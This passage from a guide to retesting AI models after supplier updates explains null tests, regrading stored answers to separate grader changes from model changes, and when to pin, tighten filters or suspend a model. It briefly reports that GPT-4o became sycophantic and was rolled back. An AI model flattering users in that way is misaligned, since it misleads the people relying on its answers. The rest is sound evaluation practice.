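Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares a model with itself. If two runs of the old version share only about five of their 20 failures, the 15 new failures are no evidence of an update. If the two runs share 18, most of the 15 probably reflect a real change. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check with an opinion survey. GPT-3.5's answers differed in 2.8% to 7.0% of cases when they ran the same version twice, but in 27% between versions.

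The organisation can then retest individual prompts. In the example, 35 prompts failed on at least one version, and running each one 20 more times on each version produces 1,400 answers. A prompt with an unchanged 25% failure rate should fail about five times on each version. If a prompt never fails on the old version but fails 15 times on the new one, the new version almost certainly handles it worse. The tester should leave the original run out of these counts, because the prompts were chosen for having failed in it.

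The organisation can't do any of this once the old version is retired, so it should collect and store repeated answers when it approves the model. Kaplan also found that most of the noise came from the model rather than the grader, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

### When the grader changes

A change in the grader can also raise the measured violation rate. If the grader is a language model, its supplier can update or retire it. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to run and grade tests, to shut down along with its graders on 30 November 2026.

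The organisation can separate the two causes by regrading stored answers. In this invented example, the reported violation rate rises from 2.0% to 3.5% after an update:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers from the old model | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Answers from the new model | 2.1% | 3.5% |

The stored answers have not changed, so the rise from 2.0% to 3.4% must come from the grader. With either grader, the new model scores only 0.1 points worse than the old one. If the old grader is no longer available, the right-hand column alone is enough to compare the models.

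As with AILuminate's reference system, the grader's errors may only partly cancel out, so people should check a sample of the answers, especially those the two graders disagree on.

A new version of a grading model can score very differently from the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared how successive versions of several models scored the same research proposals. After one update to a Mistral model, 93% of its scores were the same number. Changing the threshold could not restore distinctions that the grader no longer made.

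*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Re-marking 20 fixed essays detected four of the five shifts in the study. Safety tests may need a larger fixed set with many borderline answers, because a stricter grader may treat obvious passes and failures as before. The organisation should also store the grader's instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated a change of grader in two ways, by switching the model and by telling the same model to be stricter.

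### Holding, tightening or suspending

Once the organisation has confirmed that the model has become worse in some way, it can keep using the old version, tighten a rule or suspend use of the model.

Keeping the old version is simplest if the organisation has pinned it and the retirement date is far enough away. This gives staff time to investigate but leaves the 15 failures that the new version fixed. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI could restore the previous version in about a day, but a customer can return only to versions the supplier still offers. Pinning also doesn't help if the supplier has changed a filter or a server.

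Tightening a rule works when the new failures have something recognisable in common. The organisation can change its own filters without waiting for the supplier, but it must test the change like any other new rule. It should also recheck its existing rules, because a filter built around the old model's typical outputs may not suit the new one. For example, the invented pharmacy's output rule might miss many more wrong doses if a new version phrased them differently.

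Suspension is appropriate when a new failure breaches a hard gate and no tested rule stops it, or when the organisation can't tell what has changed. It can cover only part of the service. If the new version gave even one wrong dose for a child, the pharmacy could send dose questions to a pharmacist and let the chatbot keep explaining which syrups contain sugar. The organisation should decide what would trigger a suspension before seeing the results, for the same reason that IMDA wants pass marks set in advance. If the old version is retired before the new one has passed, the organisation has no approved model for that use.
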